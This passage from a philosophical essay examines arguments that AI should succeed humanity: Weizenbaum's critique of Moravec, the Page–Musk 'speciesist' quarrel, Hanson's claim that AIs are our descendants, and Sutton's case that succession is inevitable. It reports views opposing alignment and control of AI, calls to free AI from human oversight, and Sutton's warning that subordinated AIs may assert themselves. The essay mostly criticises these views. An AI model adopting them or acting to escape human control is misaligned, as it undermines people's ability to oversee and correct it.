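Penrose's distrust of evolution among machines does bear on descent. Natural selection has sustained life on Earth ruthlessly but stably for thousands of millions of years, and he found it "almost inconceivable" that anyone could trust a new version of the process running inside computers. Evolution among animals gives little reason for trust, since it produced parasites as readily as parental love. But the Exes' constitutions, and so any human inheritance the Exes retain, depend on this process. Penrose also dismissed the hope of resurrection. He called reconstructing the past by running physics backwards "a total misconception", because no increase in computing power would make it possible and nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough. Without resurrection, Moravec loses his claim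 that robot children would do more for their dead parents than human children would.

The angriest critic was Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychotherapist. According to Platt, he thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum, a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany, explained the comparison to Bernhard Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published in German in 2000 and in English in 2023. Without calling Moravec a Nazi, he said the two shared a degraded picture of human beings and the fantasy of creating a perfect new man, which ends with actual humans disappearing.

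Weizenbaum's argument concerns what such ideas do to living people, so it would apply even if nobody ever built a thinking robot, and he saw little point in debating whether one was feasible. Nazi propaganda called Jews vermin, which made murder easier to accept. He feared that Minsky's description of the brain as a "meat machine" could work in a similar way, by destroying reverence for people and making their possible end seem bearable. He accepted that humans process information and that scientists need models that leave things out, but he objected to the claim that a human being is *nothing but* an information-processing system.

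The obvious answer is that if people are machines, some machines deserve reverence. Minsky greatly admired minds and wanted more of them. But Weizenbaum noticed that talk of children describes in warm words an event most people would regard as a catastrophe, and that someone comforted by the words may stop asking whether the event is acceptable. This doesn't settle whether robots descend from us, but it is a reason to be suspicious when an argument relies on the word "children" to persuade.

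Weizenbaum also suggested that men who spoke of making "children" out of machines were showing "uterine envy". This is a guess about their motives and doesn't help decide whether they were right. His better argument is about descent. He said that every person is the result of an individual history, lived at a certain time in a particular society. A machine might move like a human and look uncannily like one, but "because its history is also different", it would never be a human being.

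This argument doesn't show that robots can't be humanity's heirs. Children's histories differ from their parents' too, sometimes drastically, as Weizenbaum's own did when he left Berlin at thirteen. Moravec never claimed that robots would be human beings, and he could reply that all of human culture is part of their history. But the objection does somewhat weaken the claim that robots would be "a continuation of us", which is stronger than the claim that they would be "descended from us". Human parents and children lead different lives, but nearly all of them have been infants in someone's care, grown up among other people and known that they would die. Moravec's Exes would share none of that history with us, and they would be free to rewrite whatever they did inherit.

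## The dispute between Larry Page and Elon Musk over speciesism

In the 1990s, believers in thinking machines were already calling other people's revulsion "species chauvinism". The best-known version of the complaint comes from a quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk. According to several accounts, Page, who co-founded Google and was then running it, called Musk a speciesist for siding with humans against the digital minds that might replace them.

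### Who says it happened

The best account is in *Life 3.0* by Max Tegmark (2017), an MIT physicist who heard the argument himself. Tegmark says it happened at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Over dinner, Page told Tegmark that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk argued into the small hours while a growing circle of guests listened. Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that life could only spread through the galaxy in digital form. He thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about. At times Page called him "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms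 as inferior just because they are made of silicon and not carbon.

Tegmark had some reason to favour Musk's side. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety, and Musk gave $10 million for research grants after the institute's conference that January, according to IEEE Spectrum. But Tegmark writes warmly about Page, and he published the story years before it came up in court.

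*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), supports his account. It draws on interviews with two people who had been at the party. They said Page described his utopia beside a fire pit. He predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity.

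Musk has told the story repeatedly. In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he had asked Page how they would make sure humanity was okay, and that Page had then called him a speciesist. He said there were witnesses but named none. The Christian Post gives his reply to Page as "yes, I'm a 'speciesist,' OK? You got me." That September, Isaacson's biography of Musk gave his reply as "I am pro-human". *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), adapted from the book for Time, puts the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, two years earlier than Tegmark does. Fortune (2023) says that Musk explained the disagreement to Isaacson, so he was a source for the book.

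The 2013 date also appears in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) follows the biography so closely that it puts quotation marks around a warning Isaacson had paraphrased, so it isn't independent evidence. In April 2026 Musk testified that the conversation took place in 2015, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). The two men often argued about AI, so Page could have used the word more than once, but Isaacson may have the wrong year.

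An argument in July 2015 can't be why Musk tried to stop Google from buying the AI company DeepMind at the end of 2013. It could have helped lead Musk and others to found OpenAI in December 2015. Musk told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". He had a motive to put it so strongly, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying a mission to benefit humanity. He has also explained the end of the friendship differently. According to Business Insider, he told Carlson that Page "got very upset with me about OpenAI".

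None of these accounts contains a confirmation or denial from Page. Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk Claims Google Co-Founder Is Building a "Digital God"*, says that the website Futurism asked Google for comment, but prints no answer. Later retellings mostly repeat the earlier ones, sometimes with errors. A Wall Street Journal essay, as summarised in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, dates the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. It's reasonable to believe that Page used the word, since an eyewitness published it and two other guests spoke to reporters about the evening. His reasoning is less certain, because it comes only from other people. He did tell a TED audience that Musk's wish to go to Mars and "back up humanity" was "a worthy goal", which suggests that he wasn't indifferent to human survival.

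Musk's position has been less consistent than "pro-human" suggests. In August 2014, soon after recommending Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter, he posted that he hoped humans weren't just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that this unfortunately looked more and more probable. In October 2026, he used the same image approvingly in another post. If he held his 2014 view in Napa, he and Page may have agreed about what was likely to happen but disagreed about whether to welcome it.

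### What the charge can establish

The word "speciesism" comes from arguments about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined it in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). A person who would never kick a child but thinks nothing of kicking a dog needs some reason for the difference, and "it's only a dog" isn't much of one if the kick hurts just as badly. Carried over to AI, the argument is:

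1. A being's species is not, by itself, a reason to give its interests less weight.
2. Digital minds could have interests.
3. So anyone who gives their interests less weight only because they aren't human is prejudiced.

The argument is good as far as it goes, but its second premise is only that digital minds *could* have interests. Most people who accept that think it depends on whether the minds have experiences. Reports of Page's view differ on whether consciousness matters. Isaacson has him asking why consciousness would be any less valuable if a machine could replicate it, which implies that consciousness is what matters. But in Tegmark's account, Page had set the subject aside at dinner. Perhaps he meant only that AI will become powerful whether or not it is conscious. That may be true, but nobody can be prejudiced against a machine that has no interests.

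If some digital minds do have interests, the conclusion requires equal consideration, which means giving similar interests similar weight, whoever has them. If a digital mind wants to go on existing as much as you do, its wish counts as much as yours. Yours still counts, so equal consideration gives nobody a reason to get rid of you to make room for it. Musk says he only asked how to make sure humanity is okay, and that isn't speciesist either. Someone who weighed every mind equally would have to ask the same question, because billions of human minds are at stake.

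A successionist needs another premise to get from equal consideration to replacing people. One candidate is the principle that we should produce as much total welfare as possible, combined with the forecast that digital minds would be happier or far more numerous. Some successionists may believe this, but the principle that would justify the replacement isn't about species. It would also recommend replacing living humans with happier humans, if that took few enough resources. Anyone who recoils from that already thinks that existing people have claims that a better replacement doesn't cancel.

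Another candidate is Page's reported view that the best intelligence would win. Critics of speciesism have especially little reason to accept this. Humans have won almost completely against chickens, and Singer argues that winning didn't entitle us to ignore what happens to them. If superintelligent machines arrive, humans will be the weaker party, and a machine that discounted human interests merely because they were human would be speciesist.

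Page also spoke of letting digital minds be free instead of trying to "stop or enslave" them, but stopping and enslaving are very different acts. Enslaving a conscious machine would wrong it, whereas declining to build one wrongs nobody, at least on the ordinary view that beings who never exist have no claim to be created. No digital minds of the kind Page meant existed in 2015, so his disagreement with Musk was mostly about what to build.

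The charge of speciesism also doesn't help to show that AIs are our heirs. It rests on the principle that we should weigh a mind's interests without regard to where the mind came from, so an AI's interests can't count for more because humans made it.

### Preferring your own kind

Musk seems to have given several reasons for resisting Page, and the charge of speciesism fits only one of them, "I am pro-human," which expresses loyalty to humans. He also feared that digital life would destroy what we care about, and someone could fear that without preferring humans to other minds. Isaacson also reports that Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. But if consciousness is what's precious, Page's question about conscious machines is a fair reply.

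Some of Musk's defenders have confused loyalty to humanity with belief in its superiority. Spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it* (2023) argues that humankind is special because it is the only truly intelligent life we know of. This argument is risky because it ties human worth to an ability that machines might one day share. If they became more intelligent than us, the columnist would have to prefer them.

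The reply from partiality avoids this. People who give it accept that a definition of value that required biological humans would be arbitrary, and that a digital mind's life might be worth as much as a human's, or more. But they point out that people don't choose whom to protect by ranking everyone's worth. One opponent of AI successionism says she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits, and wouldn't sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She doesn't expect others to prefer her family to their own, but she does expect them to share her interest in a world where people may have such preferences. She extends the same attitude to the human species.

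She objects to choosing replacement. If human extinction were close to inevitable, she thinks it would be worth trying to leave a good successor behind. She also accepts very gradual change in which each generation endorses the next and gives rise to it, which is roughly how humans came from apes. She contrasts this with chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. The llamas may be admirable, but the chimpanzees have still lost their future. However, the lineage argument relies partly on AI being made out of human knowledge, and the llamas aren't made out of chimpanzee knowledge. The example therefore works better against Page's case for digital life in general than against Moravec's case for robots.

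Sigal Samuel makes a more radical reply in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She answers the claim that AIs might be more valuable than humans by saying that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". If she is right, nobody can rank humans and machines from a neutral standpoint, so nobody can show that the universe would be better off with the machines. But conscious machines would be valuable to themselves in the same way, so her reply doesn't settle how we should treat them. Partiality toward humans doesn't need such a strong claim about value, since a father can admit that another child is more gifted than his own and still save his own first.

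The difficulty is that a racist could say all this. He could insist that he doesn't think other races matter less, and that he just prefers his own as he prefers his own family. Calling the preference for humans natural doesn't help, because people also have natural urges to hurt those who oppose them, and we expect them to resist those urges.

Part of the answer is that partiality has limits even within families. You may spend your savings on your daughter's education, but not steal another child's savings to pay for it. Most of the great racial wrongs, such as slavery and segregation, broke this rule, and enslaving conscious machines would too. So someone who relies on partiality to refuse succession can't also use it to excuse Moravec's "disenfranchised bondage" for robots that have moral status.

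This doesn't deal with the milder racist who harms nobody but hires, befriends and helps only people of his own race. Most of us think this is wrong, partly because race isn't a relationship. Parents and children have reasons to favour each other because they share a history of care and dependence. Two strangers of the same race don't have that history, but neither do two strangers of the same species. Humans do share an experience of life that Moravec's Exes would lack, which lets strangers understand each other. That makes species more than an arbitrary label, but it is a weaker bond than family.

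The comparison with racism also leaves out who is being asked to give something up. If one people proposed to sterilise another and settle its land with worthier inhabitants, nobody would call the threatened people racist for refusing. Succession by force or stealth would put humanity in that position, and the reply from partiality is strongest there. It is weaker against a slow, peaceful succession in which nobody dies early, people have fewer children, and digital minds gradually come to outnumber them. Racists complain about being "replaced" by immigrants and their children, and the right answer is that their own lives and rights are intact and their neighbours' children have as much claim to the future as theirs do. A successionist could say the same on behalf of digital minds with moral status. To resist, a defender of humanity would have to show that the end of the species is a different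 kind of loss from a change in a country's population, perhaps because a country's newcomers are still people who can carry on most of what its older inhabitants cared about.

### Prejudice or family feeling

Successionists who argue that people should care about AI's future because AIs are our descendants are appealing to partiality. That argument has no force for anyone who thinks favouring your own is mere prejudice.

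Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the Wall Street Journal essayist that he often hears colleagues say having children infects people with a "mind virus" that makes them too committed to the human species. He added that few people believe this but that they hold influential positions. His report is second-hand, and he names nobody. Successionists who think parental love distorts judgement about AI can't consistently appeal to that love by calling AIs our children.

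Proponents could tell impartial people that digital minds count as much as human ones, and tell people who favor their own that digital minds are family. This isn't dishonest, but each argument has to succeed on its own. The impartial argument supports equal consideration for digital minds, which is no reason to replace anyone. The partial argument has to show that AIs are close enough kin to compete with the children people already have. Partiality usually weakens with distance, so a person may accept that a machine is some sort of relation and still put her grandchildren first. Even equal love wouldn't justify replacement, since parents who love a new baby as much as their older children don't turn the older ones out of the house.

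Page doesn't seem to have claimed that AI systems are humanity's kin. If they were, in a strong enough sense, Musk's preference for humans would be closer to favouritism among his own descendants than to speciesism, which is roughly what Robin Hanson argues.

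## Robin Hanson's argument that AIs are literally our descendants

Page defended digital minds without claiming them as relatives. Hanson does claim them, and he doesn't mean it as a metaphor. He worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993 before becoming an economist, and set out his case in August 2023 in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. A few months earlier, many prominent people had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hanson thought that people who feared AI in this way were reacting as they would to an alien invasion, when the invaders were really their own offspring. His argument runs roughly like this:

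1. Evolution made us wary of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside us, but it also favours instincts to support our descendants, even ones very different from us.
2. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour.
3. For billions of years genes were mostly in DNA. For at least the last ten thousand years, most human genes have been in culture.
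4. We want AIs to share our world, so we are giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, art, markets, law and liberty.
5. When AIs help to build better AIs, they will tend to pass these features on.
6. So AIs will carry your genes, and are your descendants.
7. Human-level AIs don't exist yet, so they aren't rivals living alongside us.
8. So anyone who fights them because they are strange is making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

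Moravec described a takeover in which culture makes DNA obsolete. Hanson calls both genes, so in his account the takeover is an ordinary change of generations.

The definition of genes is circular, because it relies on the idea of descendants, which the argument then identifies by their genes. Hanson fixes this in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* by starting from the general theory of Darwinian selection. Some things tend to cause similar things in the future, which tend to do the same. Things that do this well become more common, and Hanson calls the similar future things descendants. DNA is only one way of doing this, so the account covers a teacher whose pupils become teachers as well as a bacterium that divides.

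Hanson's claim that most human genes are in culture is harder to accept. His reason is that cultural evolution now "dominates" DNA evolution, which is plausible if he means that culture changes faster. People in 1700 had nearly the same DNA as people today, and almost all the differences between their lives and ours are cultural. But the part of us that changes fastest needn't be the largest. Every generation still inherits hunger, a fear of falling and a wish for company through DNA, and we hardly notice these traits because everybody has them.

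Hanson's list of features mixes cultural and biological inheritance. Markets and democracy are cultural, but laughter mostly isn't, since babies born deaf and blind laugh without having heard or seen anyone do it. An AI could learn everything people have written about laughter and still have no use for laughing. We can only find out how many of our tendencies AIs pick up by measuring, whatever definition of "genes" we use.

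### People who leave for space

Hanson argues against hostility to AI by imagining someone who wants to stop people leaving Earth. This person says that Earth dominates now, but space is much bigger, so settlers will eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. The person concludes that, to be safe, nobody should leave. Hanson replies that once people live in both places, each side may have reason to favor itself. But before anyone has left, the settlers are just some of our descendants, and evolution can't have made us generally more hostile to one kind of descendant than another. He thinks the same is true of AIs, which will spread through "mind-space", the range of possible minds, as settlers spread through physical space.

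The comparison does show that strangeness and future power aren't enough to justify a ban. The heirs of the English colonists who sailed to Virginia in 1606 became strange to Britain and far more powerful than it, but few people in Britain now wish the colonists had stayed home. The people already living in Virginia had much better reasons to wish that. Space is mostly empty, whereas AIs would run on computers on Earth and need land and electricity that humans also use. Hanson has said that being dominated needn't mean being exterminated, since industry hasn't wiped out traditional farmers and farmers didn't wipe out all foragers. But foragers lasted longest in places that farmers couldn't reach or didn't want.

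Hanson allows, in brackets, that some hostility to space settlers might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. This exception is small for space, because anybody's grandchildren might turn out to be good settlers. For AI it seems to cover nearly everyone, since nobody's biological grandchildren are well suited to life as software unless they upload. Hanson could answer that AIs will be everyone's personal descendants because they will carry everyone's culture, but they won't carry every culture equally. A language with a million speakers and hardly any books contributes very little to a system that learns from text, and a few companies choose which features to reinforce. If all the settlers came from one family, the other families might fairly ask why they should think of the colony as theirs.

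Evolution also leads creatures to favor some descendants who don't exist yet over others. Animals choose their mates, often fussily, and so choose between possible offspring.

Hanson's imagined opponent of space travel has no evidence that the settlers would be murderous, and says "who knows?" If he did have evidence, it would be sensible to keep the rockets on the ground until someone had dealt with the danger, even though the settlers were family. So the comparison depends on Hanson's separate case that the danger from AI is small. In the Quillette essay, he argued that innovation comes mostly in small steps, that people predicted decades ahead when computers would win at chess, and that developers test AI agents often and in great detail. He also thought AIs were at least decades away from being able to replace humans at most job tasks, which was easier to believe in 2023 than it is now.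 The space comparison adds little for readers who already accept this case, and the rest will think it leaves out the danger they are worried about.

### Evolution and what we ought to want

Even if AIs are our descendants in Hanson's sense, it isn't obvious why anyone should favour them. Hanson writes that "Natural selection just does not approve of your favoring your generation over future generations," but natural selection doesn't approve or disapprove of anything. It explains why most parents love their children, but it doesn't show that they should. People who use contraception to have fewer children aren't making a mistake. The therapsids, an ancient group of animals, died out but left mammals as descendants, and it's hard to see why this should have mattered to a therapsid, even one able to foresee it.

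Hanson expected some readers to say that they care about what is right, not what evolution favors. He answered that few moral analysts would recommend giving priority to a raw fear of "the other" when the only complaint against it is that it might one day be different. He returned to the theme in September 2026 in "Don't Other AIs", a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*.

This reply is better than the appeal to natural selection, because it uses evolution to cast doubt on a feeling rather than to supply a goal. If your only objection to AI is an instinctive fear of it, it's useful to learn that the fear evolved for dealing with predators and hostile tribes, and may misfire when directed at a computer. But parental love also evolved, for looking after children who carry your DNA, and may misfire in the same way, so Hanson can't use evolution to discredit the fear without also casting doubt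 on the love.

Many people who oppose building powerful AI also do so because they think it may kill them, a reason that doesn't depend on its strangeness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up Hanson's charge in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, part of a series of essays on otherness and control. He traces some AI-risk thinking to a "fundamental mistrust" of both nature and bare intelligence, which can turn into a wish for extreme control over the universe, and he thinks we should take seriously our civilisation's wariness of people who want that much control. Hanson could share this criticism, but it applies to what some people propose to do about the danger. It doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that AIs are family.

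Several readers told Hanson that he hadn't explained why anyone should care about having AI descendants. One said that people rarely give moral weight to descendants merely for being descendants, and that they are attached to particular people, and to humanity because of traits that humans share. If that's right, people will need to know whether AIs have those traits before they care about them, and calling AIs descendants will add little to the argument.

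### How wide is the family?

In *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blogger who writes about memetics raises a different objection, that Hanson confuses memes with DNA. Memetics treats culture as a population of memes, which are ideas and habits that copy themselves from person to person. A human being carries many independent lines of inheritance, which differ in what counts as a generation, so the word "descendant" means little until someone says which line. AIs will probably inherit from our memes, but they won't inherit from our DNA unless people go to considerable trouble to arrange it. On this view, people who resist AI aren't confused about evolution, because their resistance is "one lineage complaining about competition with another lineage".

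A monk who takes a vow of celibacy and trains hundreds of novices has many cultural descendants but no biological ones. He may be delighted with this, while his parents, who wanted grandchildren, are not. Being told that the novices are "literally" their grandchildren would not console them, and Hanson's theory gives no reason to think they are mistaken, since it counts both kinds of offspring.

The blogger adds that Hanson's scheme would count the gut bacteria you excrete as your descendants. Hanson accepts cases that are nearly as odd. Besides the kicked pebbles, he counts an avalanche you start, but gives it little value because it soon stops, much as a mule's line ends because it can't breed. He ranks a computer virus that can alter its own copies above one that can't, because its line might last longer. If your novel influences other novelists, he counts them and their books as your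 descendants too, although novels depend on people to reproduce far more than people depend on novels.

Hanson's argument relies on distinguishing descendants from rivals, but if everyone who copies your culture is your descendant, many of your descendants are also your rivals. The Romans took much of their art, literature and philosophy from the Greeks, and in 146 BC a Roman army destroyed Corinth. On Hanson's definition, the Greeks were fighting people who were partly their own descendants, but it would be absurd to call the defence of Corinth an evolutionary mistake. Hanson would say that wariness was appropriate because the Romans already existed, whereas human-level AIs don't exist yet. But those AIs would begin living alongside us as soon as somebody built them, and Hanson's own theory would then allow us to be wary. People who expect this to happen can hardly be wrong to think about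 it beforehand.

Hanson's ranking does more than the definition to support his conclusion. According to him, the descendants most worth indulging are those who:

- inherit more features from you;
- most need your support;
- do the least harm to your other descendants;
- seem likely to reproduce and spread in a wide range of circumstances.

Hanson thinks advanced AIs will probably do very well on this list, because they are inheriting nearly all of our culture that they can. They would clearly spread well. They need support now, but would stop needing it once they could maintain themselves. Hanson and the people he calls "doomers" disagree about whether AIs would harm our human descendants. An AI that inherited all of Shakespeare but crowded out our grandchildren would do badly on that count, so the list gives Hanson's opponents a reason to ask for evidence of safety before indulging AIs.

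### Traits that fade

Hanson claims only that AIs will *tend* to pass on the features we give them. Small losses can become large when they compound. Suppose, as an illustration, that each generation of AIs keeps a fixed fraction *r* of some trait, such as concern for human beings, and that nothing restores what is lost. After *n* generations, the remaining fraction is *r*ⁿ.

| Generations | Remaining if each keeps 99% | Remaining if each keeps 99.9% | Time at 25 years per generation | Time at one month per generation |
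|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2,500 years | about 8 years |
| 500 | under 1% | 61% | 12,500 years | about 42 years |

These rates are invented, so the table isn't a forecast. But it shows that an unbroken lineage can lose almost everything it started with, even if every generation is very like the one before. It also shows that the result depends heavily on whether each generation keeps 99% or 99.9%, a difference that would be hard to detect.

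Hanson could point out that DNA does far worse by this standard. Your genetic contribution to your descendants halves with each generation, so after ten generations it averages about a tenth of one per cent. But the genes that replace yours come from other people, and they build bodies and feelings much like yours. When an AI lineage loses part of a trait, the replacement need not come from anything human.

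The losses in the illustration could be too high, because computers copy files exactly and an unaltered AI would lose nothing. Losses would come from redesign, and a careful designer could check each new version against the original human record to keep errors from building up. The losses could also be too low. If AIs compete, a trait that uses up an AI's resources might disappear much faster than 1% at a time, for the same reason that kindness was doubtful among Moravec's Exes.

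The speed of AI generations matters because it determines whether people alive today will live with the result. After 100 generations the loss is the same whether they took eight years or 2,500. But nobody alive today depends on the goodwill of people who will be born in 2,500 years. If AI generations lasted a month, a baby born today would, by the age of nine, depend on the goodwill of AIs 100 generations removed from the ones her parents knew when she was born.

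### Hanson's reply about human change

Hanson (2025) answers worries of this kind in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On his account, they argue that you can predict little about what a mind will want later from how it evolved or what data it learned from. For example, nobody would have predicted ice cream or artificial sweeteners from our ancestors' diet. They conclude that we can't know what today's AIs will want once they are much more powerful, and that most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us.

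Hanson thinks the argument that AIs will kill us would apply equally to our human descendants. All future creatures can be divided into a small "us" and a big "them". If they change through training or selection, we can't predict what they'll want, and they will be stronger than us. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to kill us and should prevent them from existing, even if they are human. Since hardly anyone thinks this about their great-great-grandchildren, he concludes that something is wrong with the argument.

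Some people told Hanson that the difference is speed. He replied that human culture changes pretty fast too, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter compared with the number of events that the "key creatures" live through. This is a good answer for someone who cares only about the distant future. It doesn't help people who are alive during the change, who are surely key creatures too, because an AI might live through a century's worth of events between two of their elections.

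Hanson also doubts that all human influence has to come early. There might instead be a long period in which people see how AIs behave and reward what they like. If so, the losses in the table needn't compound, because people would keep correcting them. However, a period that is long for the AIs could be very short for the people rewarding them.

When others told Hanson that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, he said he saw much less difference, because culture makes us quite pliable. When a reader argued that human descendants at least stay within the range of human emotions, Hanson answered that the range of values human minds can come up with is terrifying enough already. The history of the twentieth century supports his point, but the comparison misses what limits human change. Every human generation starts again from nearly the same baby, who wants milk, warmth and somebody's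 face. A culture that stopped caring for babies would not last long, and one that tries to abolish friendship has to try again with each generation. Birth therefore keeps restoring part of what culture loses. AIs have no such starting point unless somebody gives them one and later AIs keep it.

Another reply, apparently from one of the book's authors, compared values to the design of an engine, saying that well-informed changes to the blueprint might improve the engine but random changes would certainly break it. Hanson asked whether well-informed changes are any easier to make in human descendants than in AIs. Engineers can alter an AI and test it thousands of times, which nobody can do with human descendants. But they need to understand the values they are altering, and someone who shares those values has to stay in control of the design.

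That condition conflicts with what Hanson recommends. A reader of his review quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI development to dog breeding. Breeders select ruthlessly against aggression, so most dogs are meek, and Boudry thinks AI systems are still domesticated because humans decide which ones to develop and release. This supports Hanson's belief that AIs are now receiving features we like. But the subtitle of the Quillette essay calls on us to "free our artificial descendants" to adapt and choose what they will become. By Boudry's criterion, AIs freed from human control over their development would be feral.

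### Cultural drift

Hanson answers that human culture changes too, but he is worried about how it is changing. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which he said he was scared and that there would be "hell to pay". He argues that competition between species does more for adaptation than competition within them, and that the same is true of cultures. For most of history there were many cultures, and famine and war destroyed the ones that worked badly. In the last couple of centuries the number of cultures has fallen sharply, and so has the pressure on those that remain. Cultures still change quickly from within, but little now removes harmful changes.

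Hanson's clearest evidence of cultural drift is falling fertility. *Are AIs really our descendants?* disputes that label too, because "drift" in biology means change without selection, and it argues that selection is strong here. Time and money that people spend learning and spreading ideas can't go to having babies. Ideas once came mostly from relatives, whose interests were tied to the family's, but now come mostly from strangers, so ideas that make people childless can spread very well. If that's right, cultural inheritance already competes with biological inheritance, and with AIs that inherited only our culture, culture would have won that competition. This is awkward for Hanson, who regards low fertility as a failure but treats culture as the main thing we have to pass on.

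Hanson's unhappiness with modern culture also affects his lineage argument. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a post in which he describes loving his culture deeply but now seeing it as broken. He writes that he will stay loyal to his loved ones, but "I can't stay loyal to my culture". Yet the AIs he calls his descendants inherit his culture and not his loved ones' DNA. He may think AIs can inherit the better parts of the culture and repair the rest, but someone who feels as he does about it has less reason than most to be loyal to a machine for carrying it.

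According to the notes for The Trajectory's episode *Robin Hanson*, Hanson expects the present world order to collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive successor unless we change course radically. AIs that competed and evolved their own cultures might well be such a successor. This would cure drift in Hanson's sense, because selection would remove whatever didn't help the AIs survive. But it would also remove laughter, friendship and democracy if they didn't help. Hanson can hope that these features are useful to any advanced society, and some may be. But features that survive only because they are useful owe little to their human origin, as with Moravec's Exes. If the features don't survive, the AIs will have stopped passing on the "genes" that made them our descendants.

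In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson makes his most general case for accepting all this. He says that most of what people dislike about AI is what they would dislike about the future anyway, and that AI makes it arrive sooner. Throughout history, descendants have become strong enough to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, and their values have changed whether or not the ancestors approved. The ancestors still made great sacrifices for them. That is true, but those ancestors had raised the people they sacrificed for and could expect human grandchildren from them. The same objection applies to Moravec's comparison to a new generation of children.

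## Richard Sutton's case for accepting succession

Hanson thinks AIs are our descendants whatever we feel about them. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks we can choose whether to see them as our offspring, but that power will pass to them or to AI-enhanced humans either way. He is probably the most eminent AI researcher to argue in public for accepting succession. With Andrew Barto he developed reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the rewards it gets. According to Amii, the Alberta research institute where he is chief scientific adviser, the two wrote the field's foundational textbook. In March 2025 they won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

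### What he has said since 2023

Sutton gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the video that September in *Import AI 340* (Clark, 2023). By his account, Sutton thinks humanity will create machines that surpass us and then succeed us as the main force behind progress. Sutton expected that we could arrange a "comfortable retirement" for our species if we managed the change carefully, as Moravec had promised. According to a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, Sutton gave a speech with this message at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The venue is plausible, but the post is unreliable because it calls Sutton's "Alberta Plan" a scheme for transferring power to AI. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton describes the plan as twelve steps of research towards machines that keep learning.

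Sutton also spoke at a University of Toronto conference in 2023. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He asked whether some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, though he exempted systems such as self-driving cars. He said that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and warned that AIs held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our "successors".

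Sutton gave a 2025 keynote in Edmonton, which Amii published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he said one of humanity's jobs in the universe is to build intelligent machines, which will then design things themselves. He compared calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals to the "centralized control" of people through speech restrictions, tariffs and sanctions. He preferred "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, though he admitted that humans often "suck" at it. He also said that philosophy was only a hobby and that he spent his days programming.

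Two other Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, think advanced AI is very dangerous. Sutton told an audience in Shanghai in September 2025 that some people and organisations exaggerate the fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some may well benefit, but people who build AI also benefit when the public is calm, and we can't judge how dangerous AI is from either fact.

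In 2026 he talked mostly about how to build such machines. The Tech's report on his May lecture at MIT, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), covers his design for an agent that learns from its own experience and does not mention succession. In July he left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to found his own lab, according to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). The lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

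### The four-part argument

Sutton gave his clearest argument for succession in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for the episode *Richard Sutton*. It goes:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
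4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He called the four steps of his argument "clear and sure to happen", and Patel agreed with all of them. But the argument works only if every step holds. If each were 90% likely given the ones before it, all four would hold only about two times in three. That would support calling succession likely, but not inevitable.

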